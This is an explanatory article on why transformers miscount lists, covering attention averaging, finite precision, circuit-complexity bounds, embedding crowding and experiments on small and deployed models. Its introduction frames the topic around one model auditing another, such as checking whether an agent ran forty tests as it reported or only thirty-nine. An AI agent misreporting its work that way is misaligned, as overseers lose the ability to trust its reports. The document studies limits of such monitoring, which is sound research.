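# Theoretical limits on transformer counting and what they mean for trusting model reasoning

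## How a transformer handles a list of symbols

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors, mixes those vectors over a fixed number of layers, and predicts the next symbol. Essentially all large language models in use today are transformers. Counting is one of the simplest tasks for a transformer, simple enough that theorists can prove what the architecture can and cannot do with it, but deployed models often get it wrong.

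Language models make those errors even though they can now prove major mathematical results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open for more than fifty years, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. An internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can "blow up" to infinite speed, and Scientific American reports that the proof language Lean certified the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes proofs that non-sofic groups exist and that Connes's rigidity conjecture is false. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a string of identical items and asked how many there were. In every measurement that located a limit, the model lost count abruptly,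 at a median of 50 items and at 627 at the latest, whereas a person with a pencil has no such limit. One frontier model, claude-fable-5, counted correctly up to 317 items apart from a few slips.

The gap matters because developers increasingly ask one model to check another's work, for instance by reading an agent's action log or comparing its report with the files it changed. Some of those checks require counting, such as checking whether the agent ran forty tests, as it reported, or thirty-nine.

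### Tokens, vectors and layers

Software cuts text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, so a language model receives tokens rather than letters. The number of different possible tokens is the vocabulary size, *m*, and the number of tokens in a given input is the context length, *n*. The input layer replaces each token with its embedding, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is the embedding dimension. It usually adds a vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence, so that a "b" in third place starts out different from a "b" in seventh. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) writes the starting vector at position *i* as WE(*wᵢ*) + PE(*i*), a word embedding plus a positional encoding.

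Each layer then takes *n* vectors and returns *n* new ones. Within the layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. So an item early in the list can affect the answer only through attention.

Attention works as follows. From the vector at each position the layer computes three others, called the query, the key and the value. The score of position *j* for position *i* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, up to a scaling factor. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

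weight on *j* = exp(*sⱼ*) / (exp(*s₁*) + … + exp(*sₙ*))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output at position *i* is a weighted average, the sum of all the values each multiplied by its weight. If one score is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to that position. If all scores are equal, every position gets weight 1/*n* and the output is the plain mean. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built weight settings, uses this uniform average as one of its basic components. A model that generates text also has a mask, which removes later positions from the average so that each position draws only on itself and earlier ones.

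### Why an average loses the count

If we leave positions out for now and represent the symbol *a* by the vector (1, 0) and *b* by (0, 1), the mean over "a b" is (1/2, 1/2). The mean over "a b a b" is also (1/2, 1/2), even though that string has twice as many *a*'s.

Uneven weights do not help. Suppose a position gives score *s* to every *a* and score *t* to every *b*. The share of weight on *a* is eˢ/(eˢ + eᵗ) in the short string and 2eˢ/(2eˢ + 2eᵗ) in the long one, which are equal because the 2s cancel. Every *a* in the long string therefore ends the layer with the same vector as the *a* in the short one, and likewise for every *b*. The same holds at each later layer, so no number of layers can separate the two strings. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for any sequence and its doubled copy, where the correct count doubles but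 the output does not change. The paper adds that proportions do not pose this difficulty, so a network of this kind can work out that half the items are *a*, but not that there are two of them.

The trouble is that the weights must add up to 1. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) examines what this means for the most selective attention possible when the task is to count grid cells of one colour. A head that puts all its weight on cells of the right colour returns 1, however many such cells there are. The paper gives this as the reason the standard transformer trained in its experiments failed at the task.

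So the network needs some information about position or length. One cheap source is a special token at the start of every input, with a coordinate of its own. Uniform attention over *n* symbols and one start token then gives that coordinate the value 1/(*n* + 1), as Yang and colleagues point out, and strings that looked alike come apart:

| Input | Mean without a start token (a, b) | Mean with a start token (a, b, start) | a ÷ start |
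|---|---|---|---|
| a b | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 |
| a b a b | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 2 |
| a b a b a b | (1/2, 1/2) | (3/7, 3/7, 1/7) | 3 |

The last column is the count. Computing it requires a division, which a feed-forward network can only approximate. Yehudai and colleagues worked out the resources this approximation requires as part of their analysis of counting one symbol in a mixed sequence.

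The mask also helps distinguish some strings. In "a b a b", the third position averages over "a b a" and gets (2/3, 1/3), a vector that occurs nowhere in "a b", so the two strings have different representations from the second layer on. But in a string of only *a*'s, every position averages over copies of the same vector and gets that vector back, so without positional information, the mask isn't enough to distinguish four *a*'s from five.

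Positional information also makes counting harder to learn, as *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes. A count depends only on which items are in the list and how often each occurs, not on their order. Once the vectors carry positions, however, every reordering of the list gives the network a different input, and it has to learn from data that they all have the same answer. The number of orderings grows factorially with the length of the list.

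### Finite precision

A computer stores each number in a limited number of bits, which makes counting harder for a transformer because its counts tend to be small fractions. Yang and colleagues explain that, under common assumptions about the architecture, all values inside the network stay below a bound, so a raw count *C* is hard to store and constructions usually store *C*/*n* instead, where *n* is the length of the list. As lists grow, neighbouring fractions get closer together. The fractions 1/10 and 1/11 differ by about 0.009, while 1/300 and 1/301 differ by about 0.00001. The 16-bit format bf16, common in language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so it rounds 1/300 and 1/301 to the same number.

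Barbero and colleagues proved a general version, which compares a long sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once more. If the positional information fades with distance, the final vectors for the two inputs become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. At some length the difference becomes too small for the number format to represent, and from there on the model must give both inputs the same answer. They call this representational collapse, and they measured it in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, with prompts asking for the number of ones in a string of ones. The difference approached the limit of machine precision at around 50 ones. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

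The theorem depends on its assumption about fading positions, and the figure of 50 comes from one model and one kind of prompt. Claude-fable-5 counts about six times as far on strings with a delimiter between the items. Long runs of the same token are still bad inputs for other models, because transformers average over tokens and round their numbers.

### A single pass and written steps

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one token, which completes a single pass. The number of layers is the same for a list of ten items and a list of ten thousand, so the number of consecutive computation steps does not grow with the list.

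After producing a token, a chat model appends it to the input and runs the whole network again, repeating this for every token it writes. The text it writes before the answer is called written steps, or chain of thought. A model that must reply with a bare number has to compute the count in one pass, but if it first writes "1 apple, 2 pear, 3 apple", it can spread the work over many passes and use what it has already written. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the limits on number of layers, precision and output length as separate constraints, and reports that relaxing any of them adds to what a transformer can compute. Written steps relax the limit on output length, which can greatly expand what the model can compute. Many of the best-known impossibility results apply only to a single pass.

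### Three meanings of "can"

"Can a transformer count?" combines several questions that have different answers. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) treats them separately.

Expressivity concerns whether any setting of the weights can do a task. One such task is majority, which is deciding whether a string contains more *a*'s than *b*'s. If each *a* is represented by +1 and each *b* by −1, their uniform average is positive exactly when the *a*'s outnumber the *b*'s. One attention head is therefore enough for strings of any length, as long as the numbers are precise enough. Averaging loses the total count, but majority depends only on the proportions.

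Learnability is whether training finds weights that perform the task. The standard example of a task that is hard to learn is parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Suitable weights exist, since Yang and colleagues note that the original transformer's wave-shaped positional encodings and a table lookup are enough to recognize parity. Yet when Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on parity, the networks failed to fit even their training data. The researchers take this as a sign that the obstacle is optimization, the search for good weights.

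Length generalization is a trained network's ability to succeed on inputs longer than any in training. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers to count tokens in sequences of length 50, with a vocabulary of 32, and tested them on sequences of up to 400. The error rose sharply once the test sequences were longer than 50. Results are better for majority. Altabaa and colleagues trained on strings of 8 to 32 symbols and found networks that still worked on strings of up to 256.

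The paper counts a task as solved if at least one network, among all the sizes, positional encodings and random starts tried, reaches 90% accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100. Because this standard is lenient, the failures are stronger evidence of a limitation. But a "solved" task may still fall short of the exact count that someone auditing a log would want.

### AC0, TC0 and the limit on a single pass

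To prove limits on what a transformer can do in a single pass, theorists compare the pass with a Boolean circuit, a much older model of computation. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, without loops, that takes in bits and outputs an answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a task for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length.

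AC0 is the class of tasks that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. The AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority.

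*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) defines TC0 with threshold gates, which test whether at least *k*, or at most *k*, of their inputs are 1. Counting is easy with these gates. An "at least 7" gate and an "at most 7" gate, joined by an AND gate, test whether a string has exactly seven ones. If a circuit has three such gates for every number from 0 to *n*, the string's length, only the AND gate for the correct count outputs 1. The circuit has depth two and about 3*n* gates.

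Merrill and Sabharwal proved that every task a transformer can perform in a single pass lies inside TC0, provided that its numbers have a precision of order log *n* bits. That is enough to write down any position in the input, which takes about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and about 20 for a million. The proof rebuilds the network as a circuit. A shallow threshold circuit can carry out each operation within a layer, and since the number of layers is constant, the depth of the whole circuit is too. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the threshold gates are needed to average over *n* positions. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a simple program with little memory can print the circuit for each input length. Without this condition, called uniformity, a circuit family can solve problems for which no algorithm exists, so comparing transformers with it would mean little.

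*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) sets out the history of this result. Merrill and colleagues first proved a TC0 bound for an idealized attention that splits its weight equally among the top-scoring positions. Merrill and Sabharwal then extended it to softmax attention, which real models use. In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) showed that the bound still holds with more exact arithmetic, even if the number of bits grows polynomially with the input length.

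Less exact arithmetic lowers the limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a constant number of bits, a single pass can compute only functions in AC0, a class that excludes majority, the task of telling which of two symbols is more common. Every deployed model uses number formats of constant size, so taken literally, the result means that none of them can compute majority beyond some length. But it is not much of a guide at the lengths that matter, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit. The networks of Altabaa and colleagues learned majority well at 256 symbols. Merrill and Sabharwal give the same warning about their own theorem, which does not rule out success on hard problems when the input is small.

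Chiang's example of a task that the TC0 bound excludes is evaluating logical formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). No single pass can do this for formulas of every length if, as most researchers assume, TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits may deepen slowly as inputs grow. The bound does not exclude counting. Counting *n* items means adding up *n* ones and zeros, and Chiang lists adding *n* numbers among the operations known to lie within TC0, along with comparing, multiplying and dividing two numbers.

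The bound is only an upper limit, though, and does not guarantee that a transformer can solve everything within it. If a task is in TC0, some family of threshold circuits solves it, but this does not give us transformer weights that solve it, let alone weights that training would find. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers are known to solve every task in TC0 if the embedding dimension can grow polynomially with the input length, but in a real model that dimension is fixed. Altabaa and colleagues write that calling a task easy under this type of theory means only that the theory does not rule it out.

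The bound also rules out less than some people think. It gives no reason to believe that a single pass cannot add two multi-digit numbers, although Yuan and colleagues say it does. Adding two numbers is inside TC0, and by Chiang's account it does not even need majority gates. The theorem also does not apply to a model that rereads its own output, a case that Merrill and Sabharwal expressly set aside.

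Miscounted lists must therefore be explained by quantities that the circuit classes leave out. The first candidates are the vocabulary size *m*, which is the number of different tokens, and the embedding dimension *d*, which is how many numbers the model has for telling those tokens apart.

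## Counting one symbol in a mixed sequence

In the string "a a b b a c c d a", the last symbol occurs 4 times, counting its final appearance. Yehudai and colleagues, who presented their work at the UAI conference in August 2026, call the task of finding this number query count. They argue that it is easy when the embedding dimension *d* is at least as large as the vocabulary size *m*, and that in larger vocabularies the embeddings crowd together until exact counting becomes almost unlearnable. This explains why one simple way of counting fails, but it explains less about trained networks, which often fail on long lists or high counts even with few symbols and plenty of dimensions.

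### One direction for each symbol

The simplest construction gives each symbol its own dimension, which requires *d* to be at least *m*. With four symbols and four dimensions, "a" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A head with uniform attention averages the nine vectors and produces (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), which is the count of each symbol divided by the string's length.

The network still has to pick out the right entry. Each layer adds its input to its output through a residual connection, so the vector at the last position becomes the histogram plus the embedding of "a", or (13/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9). Only the entry for the queried symbol can exceed 1. A feed-forward network with one neuron per symbol can subtract 1 from each entry and replace negative results with 0, which leaves 4/9 for "a" and 0 for the others. Multiplying by the length, 9, gives the count, 4. The theorem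 states that the count is exact at any context length, but Yehudai and colleagues write the attention output as a sum when it is an average. A network that handles lists of several lengths therefore needs another way to get the length, such as a start token.

With fewer dimensions than symbols, some embeddings must overlap. Suppose there are only three dimensions for the same four symbols. The symbols "a", "b" and "c" can take the three perpendicular directions, and "d" can sit at an equal angle to each, at (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). The single "d" in the string now raises the reading for "a" from 4 to 4.58, which rounds to 5.

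The size of the error depends on the largest overlap between two symbols, meaning the dot product of their embeddings, which have length 1. The Welch bound implies that if *m* is at least 2*d*, some pair of symbols must overlap by at least 1/√(2*d* − 1). In a string split evenly between those two symbols, the histogram is then wrong by at least (*n*/2)/√(2*d* − 1). Yehudai and colleagues set *n* equal to *d*, which makes the error grow like √*n*. If the model's size is fixed and the list grows, the error grows faster, in proportion to *n*.

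Real models have far more tokens than dimensions. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) lists about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 dimensions for Llama 3 70B, and about 262,000 tokens and 5,376 dimensions for Gemma 3 27B. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that some pair of tokens must overlap by at least 0.015, so 33 copies of one would shift the count of the other by one half. This figure is for the worst pair, and in a list of many different tokens, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The theorem applies only to this method, in which attention averages all the tokens and later steps separate them.

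### Letting attention do the selecting

The second construction, CountAttend, makes attention pick out the matching symbols. The last position gives a score *s* to every copy of its own symbol and 0 to everything else. In the example there are four matches and five other symbols, so the weight on each "a" is

eˢ / (4eˢ + 5)

With *s* = 5 this is 0.248, and it approaches 1/4 as *s* grows. To read it out, the construction adds a coordinate that is 1 at the last position and 0 elsewhere. The average of that coordinate is the weight that the last position gives to itself, which is one divided by the count. This marker is positional information, so the argument about doubled strings does not apply.

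The other symbols add only a small error. The inverse of the weight is 4 + 5e⁻ˢ, or 4.03 when *s* is 5. In general, it rounds to the right count once *s* exceeds ln(2*n*), which is 7.6 for a thousand tokens and 14.5 for a million.

Overlap between embeddings has little effect on this method. If no two symbols overlap by more than *J*, the required score rises only from ln(2*n*) to ln(2*n*)/(1 − *J*). Yehudai and colleagues show that random vectors keep *J* small as long as *d* is somewhat larger than the logarithm of *m*. By their formula, 128,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions almost always have overlaps below 0.12, which raises the required score by about 14 percent. So a solution exists with *d* well below *m*, as Yehudai and colleagues state.

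The objection to CountAttend concerns its last step, in which a feed-forward network must turn 1/4 into 4. With one hidden layer, the network can compute only functions made of straight segments, so it has to approximate the curve 1/*x* piece by piece. The construction uses four neurons for every possible count, about 4*n* in total, and according to a lemma, the network's width must grow in proportion to *n*.

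The proof of that lemma relies on the claim that the chain needs a bend within every three consecutive counts, which is false for large counts. A straight line through the points for 97 and 100 gives 98.02 and 99.02 at the two counts in between, and both round correctly. Bends at the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, ... are almost enough. Each segment, such as the one from 81 to 100, is never more than 1 too high, so lowering the chain by one half reduces every error to at most one half, and slightly closer bends bring it below that. The width therefore only has to grow like √*n*, or about 1,000 neurons for a list of a million items.

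A language model may not need the inversion, because it answers by scoring each possible output token and choosing the one with the highest score. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) proves that a single hidden neuron is enough if the output layer has a separate score for every count. The output layer then grows with the largest count, but a language model already has output vectors for its number tokens.

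### Why large counts are hard

Whichever way the network reads the weight, neighbouring counts get closer together as they grow:

| Counts | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1/3 and 1/4 | 0.083 |
| 99 and 100 | 1/99 and 1/100 | 0.0001 |
| 999 and 1,000 | 1/999 and 1/1,000 | 0.000001 |

To produce the count, the network has to scale each of these gaps back up to 1, which means multiplying by 12 in the first row, by about 10,000 in the second and by about a million in the third. This factor grows with the square of the count, and the network multiplies any error in the weight by the same factor.

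Rounding sets a hard limit on a count held in one number. The bf16 format has eight significant binary digits, enough to separate 1/99 from 1/100. The first neighbouring fractions it rounds to the same value are 1/190 and 1/191. The other common 16-bit format, fp16, has eleven significant binary digits and keeps neighbouring fractions distinct past 1/1,400. A network can exceed these limits by spreading the count over several numbers.

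The representational collapse that Barbero and colleagues described in 2024 is the general form of this problem. They pointed out that quantization, which stores a model in fewer bits to make it faster, causes the collapse at shorter lengths. They also acknowledged that the rotary encoding in many current models does not always meet their theorem's assumption about fading positions. But in simulations of a single untrained layer, the vectors converged at similar lengths under all the positional encodings they tried.

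Rounding was probably not the main cause of the errors they saw in a deployed model. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to add up a row of ones, to count the ones in a string of ones, to count them in a string where about 70 percent of the digits were ones, and to count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Accuracy fell quickly as the inputs got longer. When adding up about a hundred ones or more, the model tended to answer "100", which was by far its most common answer on that task. The authors suggest that it was estimating the total instead of counting. That seems right, since rounding would make 190 hard to distinguish from 191 but would not explain a preference for a round number.

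### A bound for networks of any depth

Both constructions use one layer, and a deeper network might find a better method. Yehudai and colleagues therefore prove a bound for any number of layers. It uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Consider sequences of *N* copies of one symbol followed by one final symbol. For at least one such sequence, Theorem 4.5 states,

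error ≥ *N*/2 − *R* · (*H* · *K₁* · *K₂*)ᴸ / (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1)

Here *R* is the greatest length of any embedding vector, *L* is the number of layers, and *H* is the number of attention heads per layer. *K₁* bounds how much a head's value step can stretch a vector, and *K₂* is the Lipschitz constant of the feed-forward networks.

The proof uses the two symbols, *u* and *v*, whose embeddings are closest together. One sequence is *N* copies of *u* followed by *u*, and the other is *N* copies of *v* followed by *u*. The correct counts of *u* differ by *N*, but the inputs are nearly alike, and the network can amplify the difference between them only by a limited amount. If its outputs differ by less than *N*, its count for at least one of the sequences must be wrong by at least half the shortfall.

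We still need to show that two of the symbols have embeddings close together. We draw a ball around each embedding, with a radius of half the smallest distance between any two, so that no balls overlap. All *m* balls fit inside a ball slightly larger than the one of radius *R* that holds the embeddings. Comparing volumes shows that the smallest distance is at most 2*R*/(*m*^(1/*d*) − 1).

The paper's explanation of the formula wrongly states that *m*^(1/*d*) approaches 1 as *m* increases with *d* fixed, so that the denominator goes to zero and the bound takes effect. In fact, *m*^(1/*d*) grows with *m*. It approaches 1 when *d* grows, and the subtracted term then becomes so large that the theorem gives no useful bound. The correct reading still supports the paper's general idea, since a larger vocabulary in the same number of dimensions makes the subtracted term smaller and the bound stronger.

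For real models the bound is much too weak to matter. With *d* = 4,096 and *m* = 128,000, *m*^(1/*d*) − 1 is about 0.0029, and dividing by it multiplies the subtracted term by about 350. If the embeddings have length 1 and each of 32 layers can stretch differences by a factor of 2, the stretch over all layers is 2³², about four billion, and the theorem guarantees an error only for lists of more than three trillion tokens. A real layer has dozens of heads, so its factor is probably well above 2. The formula also leaves out the residual connections, which would raise the total stretch further.

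The result does not depend on vocabulary size. Two points in a ball of radius *R* are never more than 2*R* apart, while the volume argument guarantees only that some pair lies within about 700*R*. The volume argument improves on 2*R* only if *m* is larger than 2ᵈ, which has more than 1,200 digits for *d* = 4,096 and is 65,536 even for *d* = 16. The paper's experiments use at most 512 symbols. With 2*R* in place of the volume bound, the theorem shows that a network with a limited stretch fails on long enough lists, whatever its vocabulary size. This limit on length agrees with the shrinking gaps in the table.

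### Threshold or gradual decline

In their abstract, Yehudai and colleagues report "a strict performance drop at the theoretical threshold", which is *d* = *m*. They tested this by training small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on sequences of 50, 100 or 200 tokens, with vocabulary sizes from 16 to 512. They measured the average error divided by the expected count, so a score of 0.1 means the answer is off by a tenth of that count on average. Their baseline was a guesser that always answers *n*/*m*.

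The networks easily beat the guesser on small vocabularies. As the vocabulary grew, their error rose steadily, but it reached the guesser's only when *m* was well above *d*. Networks with 64 dimensions declined more slowly than those with 16 or 32. Adding layers and heads to a network with 64 dimensions also delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The paper's description of the curves, "degrades steadily as the vocabulary size expands", fits this gradual decline better than its abstract does.

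The theory gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold either. With 64 dimensions, the minimum overlap under the Welch bound is 0 at 64 symbols, 0.016 at 65, 0.089 at 128 and 0.117 at 512. Interference therefore starts small once *m* exceeds *d*, then levels off. The set-up also makes a threshold hard to locate, because the counts shrink as the vocabulary grows. With 50 tokens and 512 symbols, the expected count of the queried symbol is about 1.1, so a network that always answered 1 would do well.

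Behrens and colleagues tested the region below *d* = *m* more directly. In their task, the network outputs how often each position's symbol occurs in the sequence, so "A B D D B B" becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. They trained one-layer networks on sequences of 10 tokens with 32 symbols, varying the embedding dimension and the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 128. They found two strategies that correspond closely to the two constructions above. In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward layer has one neuron for each symbol and looks up the right total. In relation-based counting, attention compares the symbols with each other, and the network needs very few hidden neurons.

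Small details of a network's design determined which strategy it could use. With softmax attention and a start token, a network reached 99.9 percent accuracy using only two hidden neurons and 45 dimensions. The start token gets the attention weight left over from the matching symbols, so its weight shows how many matches there are. Without a start token, softmax makes the weights on the ordinary symbols add up to 1 regardless of the count, and the network needed at least 32 hidden neurons, one per symbol.

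Several of these networks were nearly perfect with far fewer than 32 dimensions. A count is a whole number, so rounding removes a little interference, and softmax can suppress the weight on similar symbols. Behrens and colleagues proved that ⌈log₂(*m* + 1)⌉ + 2 dimensions are enough for a softmax network. For 32 symbols the formula gives 8 (the paper gives 7), and the smallest networks that learned the task had about that many dimensions. For a vocabulary of 128,000 it gives 19.

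So *d* = *m* is the limit of the uniform-average method, and training can find other methods. But the evidence comes from short sequences. Behrens and colleagues note that the margin for rounding error shrinks as sequences get longer, and their results weakened at 30 tokens with the same amount of training. The amount of training may also explain part of the decline that Yehudai and colleagues saw, since they trained each network on about 1.5 million sequences, while Behrens and colleagues used 5 million much shorter ones.

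### Layer normalization and how the network gives its answer

Practical transformers use layer normalization, which these theories leave out. It rescales each vector to a standard length, and usually then multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor. Rescaling discards the vector's original length, so it might destroy a count stored there. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, October 2026) works out the effect of layer normalization for a single attention head that counts the spaces in a string of spaces and letters. The input has only two symbols and an end marker, so vocabulary size does not affect the result.

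In a string of *c* spaces, the vector at the end marker lies on the straight line from the marker's embedding to the space's embedding, a fraction *c*/(*c* + γ) of the way along, where γ is the weight of the marker relative to one space. If γ is 1, the fraction is 0.75 for three spaces and 0.80 for four, but 0.9900 for 99 and 0.9901 for 100. A larger γ makes the steps more even, but once γ is far above the highest count, each step is only about 1/γ.

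Shaffy and colleagues first suppose that the network outputs the count as one number, which is then rounded. To be right for every string up to length *n*, γ has to grow like *n*², and the output step must magnify the position by about as much. Two vectors can share that work, so each needs a length proportional to *n*. Normalization changes this cost, depending on where it sits:

| Layer normalization | Vector length needed to count up to *n*, for fixed *d* |
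|---|---|
| None | grows like *n* |
| After attention, no learned factors | grows like *n*^(3/2) |
| After attention, learned factors | grows like *n*^(3/4) |
| Before attention, learned factors | grows like *n* |
| Before attention, no learned factors | no length is enough beyond a limit of order e^√*d* |

Normalizing after attention is the most efficient option, even though it discards the vector's length. It moves the counts from the line onto an arc of a circle, where the count becomes an angle. The arc is almost straight near its start, so the steps stay more even and less correction is needed at the output. The absolute limit in the last row matters little in practice, because e^√*d* is about 6 × 10²⁷ at 4,096 dimensions and learned factors remove the limit anyway.

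A network that scores every possible count and picks the best, as a language model does with its output tokens, only has to tell neighbouring counts apart. Vectors of a fixed size can do that at any length if the arithmetic is exact, but the right count wins by a smaller margin as strings get longer. In networks that Shaffy and colleagues trained, the smallest margin fell from about 0.001 for strings of up to 100 symbols to 0.000001 for strings of up to 1,000. They used 64-bit arithmetic, and margins that small would be hard to represent reliably in a 16-bit format.

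Training was slow even on this tiny problem. Without normalization, networks for strings of up to 250 symbols got about 99 percent of unseen cases right after 20 million updates, but only one run in six was correct on every possible input. For strings of up to 500, accuracy was 97 to 98 percent after 100 million updates. Weights that solve the problem exist in all these cases, so the obstacle is learning them.

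Shaffy and colleagues also suggest that a trained model fails on longer lists because training enlarges its weights just enough for the lengths it covers, and counting further would take larger weights. This is a hypothesis for large models, since their proofs cover only one attention head. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, they found that the representations of neighbouring counts from 91 to 100 were less than half as far apart as those from 1 to 10, for lists of 256 items. This crowding may have a different cause, because their simple model predicts even spacing when the total length is fixed, as it was in this test.

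### Lists longer than those in training

Yehudai and colleagues trained networks that failed on sequences longer than those in training, even though the networks had up to 64 dimensions for a vocabulary of only 32 symbols. Having at least as many dimensions as symbols evidently does not ensure that a network learns a method that works at every length.

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2025) separated the length of the list from the size of the count, which usually change together. They trained transformers with up to four layers and 1,024 dimensions, using five ways of handling position. In one task with ten different symbols, the network had to report at each position how often that position's symbol had occurred so far. The test sequences were longer than any in training, but no count went above 10, so every correct answer was a number the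 networks had already learned to give. Four-layer networks scored 100 percent with no positional encoding, with the original sinusoidal encoding and with learned position vectors. A network with rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their position, scored 52.5 percent. Rotary encoding favours nearby tokens, and Chang and Bisk think this makes it hard to treat all copies of a symbol alike.

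Counts beyond the training range were much harder. Chang and Bisk trained networks to count up to 50 items and tested them on up to 100. During training the count could start from any number, so the networks were trained to output "87" without ever seeing 87 items. Four-layer networks with rotary encoding reached 98.9 percent. The other four types scored between 46 and 84 percent, and rotary encoding also failed when the test lists were four times as long as the training lists. These are the best results from five runs, each measured at its best point, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

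This probably explains part of what Yehudai and colleagues saw. With 32 symbols, the average count rises from about 1.6 in 50 tokens to 12.5 in 400, so their longer tests also involved higher counts.

Older recurrent networks did far better. They read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward, so adding one more item is the same operation at every step. A transformer has no such step to repeat, because it processes all positions at once and can build one result on another only from layer to layer. With a single layer, an LSTM went beyond its training range without errors on all of Chang and Bisk's tasks, and a plain recurrent network fell slightly short on only one. S4, Mamba and RWKV, newer designs that simplify the state update so that training can run in parallel, did worse, and none succeeded on every task.

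Symbols that never appeared in training cause a separate problem, because their embeddings are still random noise. When Yehudai and colleagues gave symbols fixed random vectors, or represented numbers by their size, the networks could also count new symbols. The absolute error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew. This is only weak evidence against crowding being the main obstacle, because average counts shrink as the vocabulary grows and absolute errors tend to shrink with them.

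### Four pretrained models

Yehudai and colleagues also tested four language models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters: Phi 3.5 Mini, the smallest Gemma 2, and the three-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. They gave each model an array of numbers and asked how often one of the numbers appeared. The answer had to be a single number, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. The arrays held 5 to 30 items drawn from 2, 4 or 8 different numbers, with ten arrays for each combination.

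Errors rose steeply with length for Llama and Gemma. Qwen and Phi did much better, though their errors also rose with length, especially when the sequence contained more distinct numbers. The authors attribute the difference to training data, since Qwen was trained on a lot of code and mathematics, and Phi mostly on synthetic text about reasoning. They interpret the remaining errors as a limit of the architecture.

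The test cannot show that, because all four models have embedding dimensions in the thousands and needed to tell apart at most eight numbers, so *d* was always far larger than *m*. If *m* instead means each model's whole vocabulary, it never changed during the experiment. Behrens and colleagues similarly found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were rarely right about counts above five in lists of ten items drawn from twelve kinds. Neither crowding nor rounding can easily explain errors on lists that short. The large effect of training data suggests that these models had not learned a good method, and newer models have since counted hundreds of identical items.

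## Finding the most frequent item and comparing two lists

A network counting the *a*'s in a list can ignore every other symbol, but to find how often the most frequent item occurs, it has to consider them all. In "b c a c a b", every symbol occurs twice, so whichever of them comes next will become the most frequent. A program that reads the list from left to right therefore has to keep a tally for every symbol until the end. Comparing two lists is similar, since any item on the first might be missing from the second.

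In the task Yehudai and colleagues call "most frequent element," a model must report how many times the most common item appears, not which item it is. They prove that a single attention layer needs a minimum capacity for this task. Their proof turns a comparison of two lists into a question about the most frequent item.

### What a single attention layer has to carry

A network that finds the highest frequency of any item in a list can also solve set disjointness, the problem of deciding whether two sets have no item in common. If neither of two lists repeats an item, the highest frequency in the combined list is 2 if they share an item and 1 if they don't. For example, plum occurs twice when "apple, plum" is combined with "plum, fig", but nothing occurs more than once when "apple, plum" is combined with "pear, fig".

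Set disjointness takes a lot of communication. Suppose Alice has the first list, Bob has the second, and Alice sends Bob one message. Each of the four items is either on her list or not, so she could have any of 16 lists. Three bits allow only eight messages, so at least two of her lists produce the same message. Those two lists differ in some item, say plum. If Bob's list is just "plum", the right answer depends on which of the two lists Alice has, and he can't tell. She therefore needs four bits, or *k* bits for *k* possible items. Yehudai and colleagues rely on a 1979 theorem by Andrew Yao, which gives the same minimum when Bob can send messages back.

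Alice and Bob can use a one-layer transformer to solve their problem. They put their lists one after the other, followed by a final token that both know in advance, and compute the attention output at that token together:

1. For each head, Alice adds up the exponentials of her items' scores and sends Bob the sum.
2. Bob adds the sum for his own items and sends back the total, which is the denominator of all the attention weights.
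3. Alice computes her items' share of the weighted average, a vector of *d* numbers, and sends it to Bob.
4. Bob adds his items' share. He can now run the feed-forward network by himself, however large it is.

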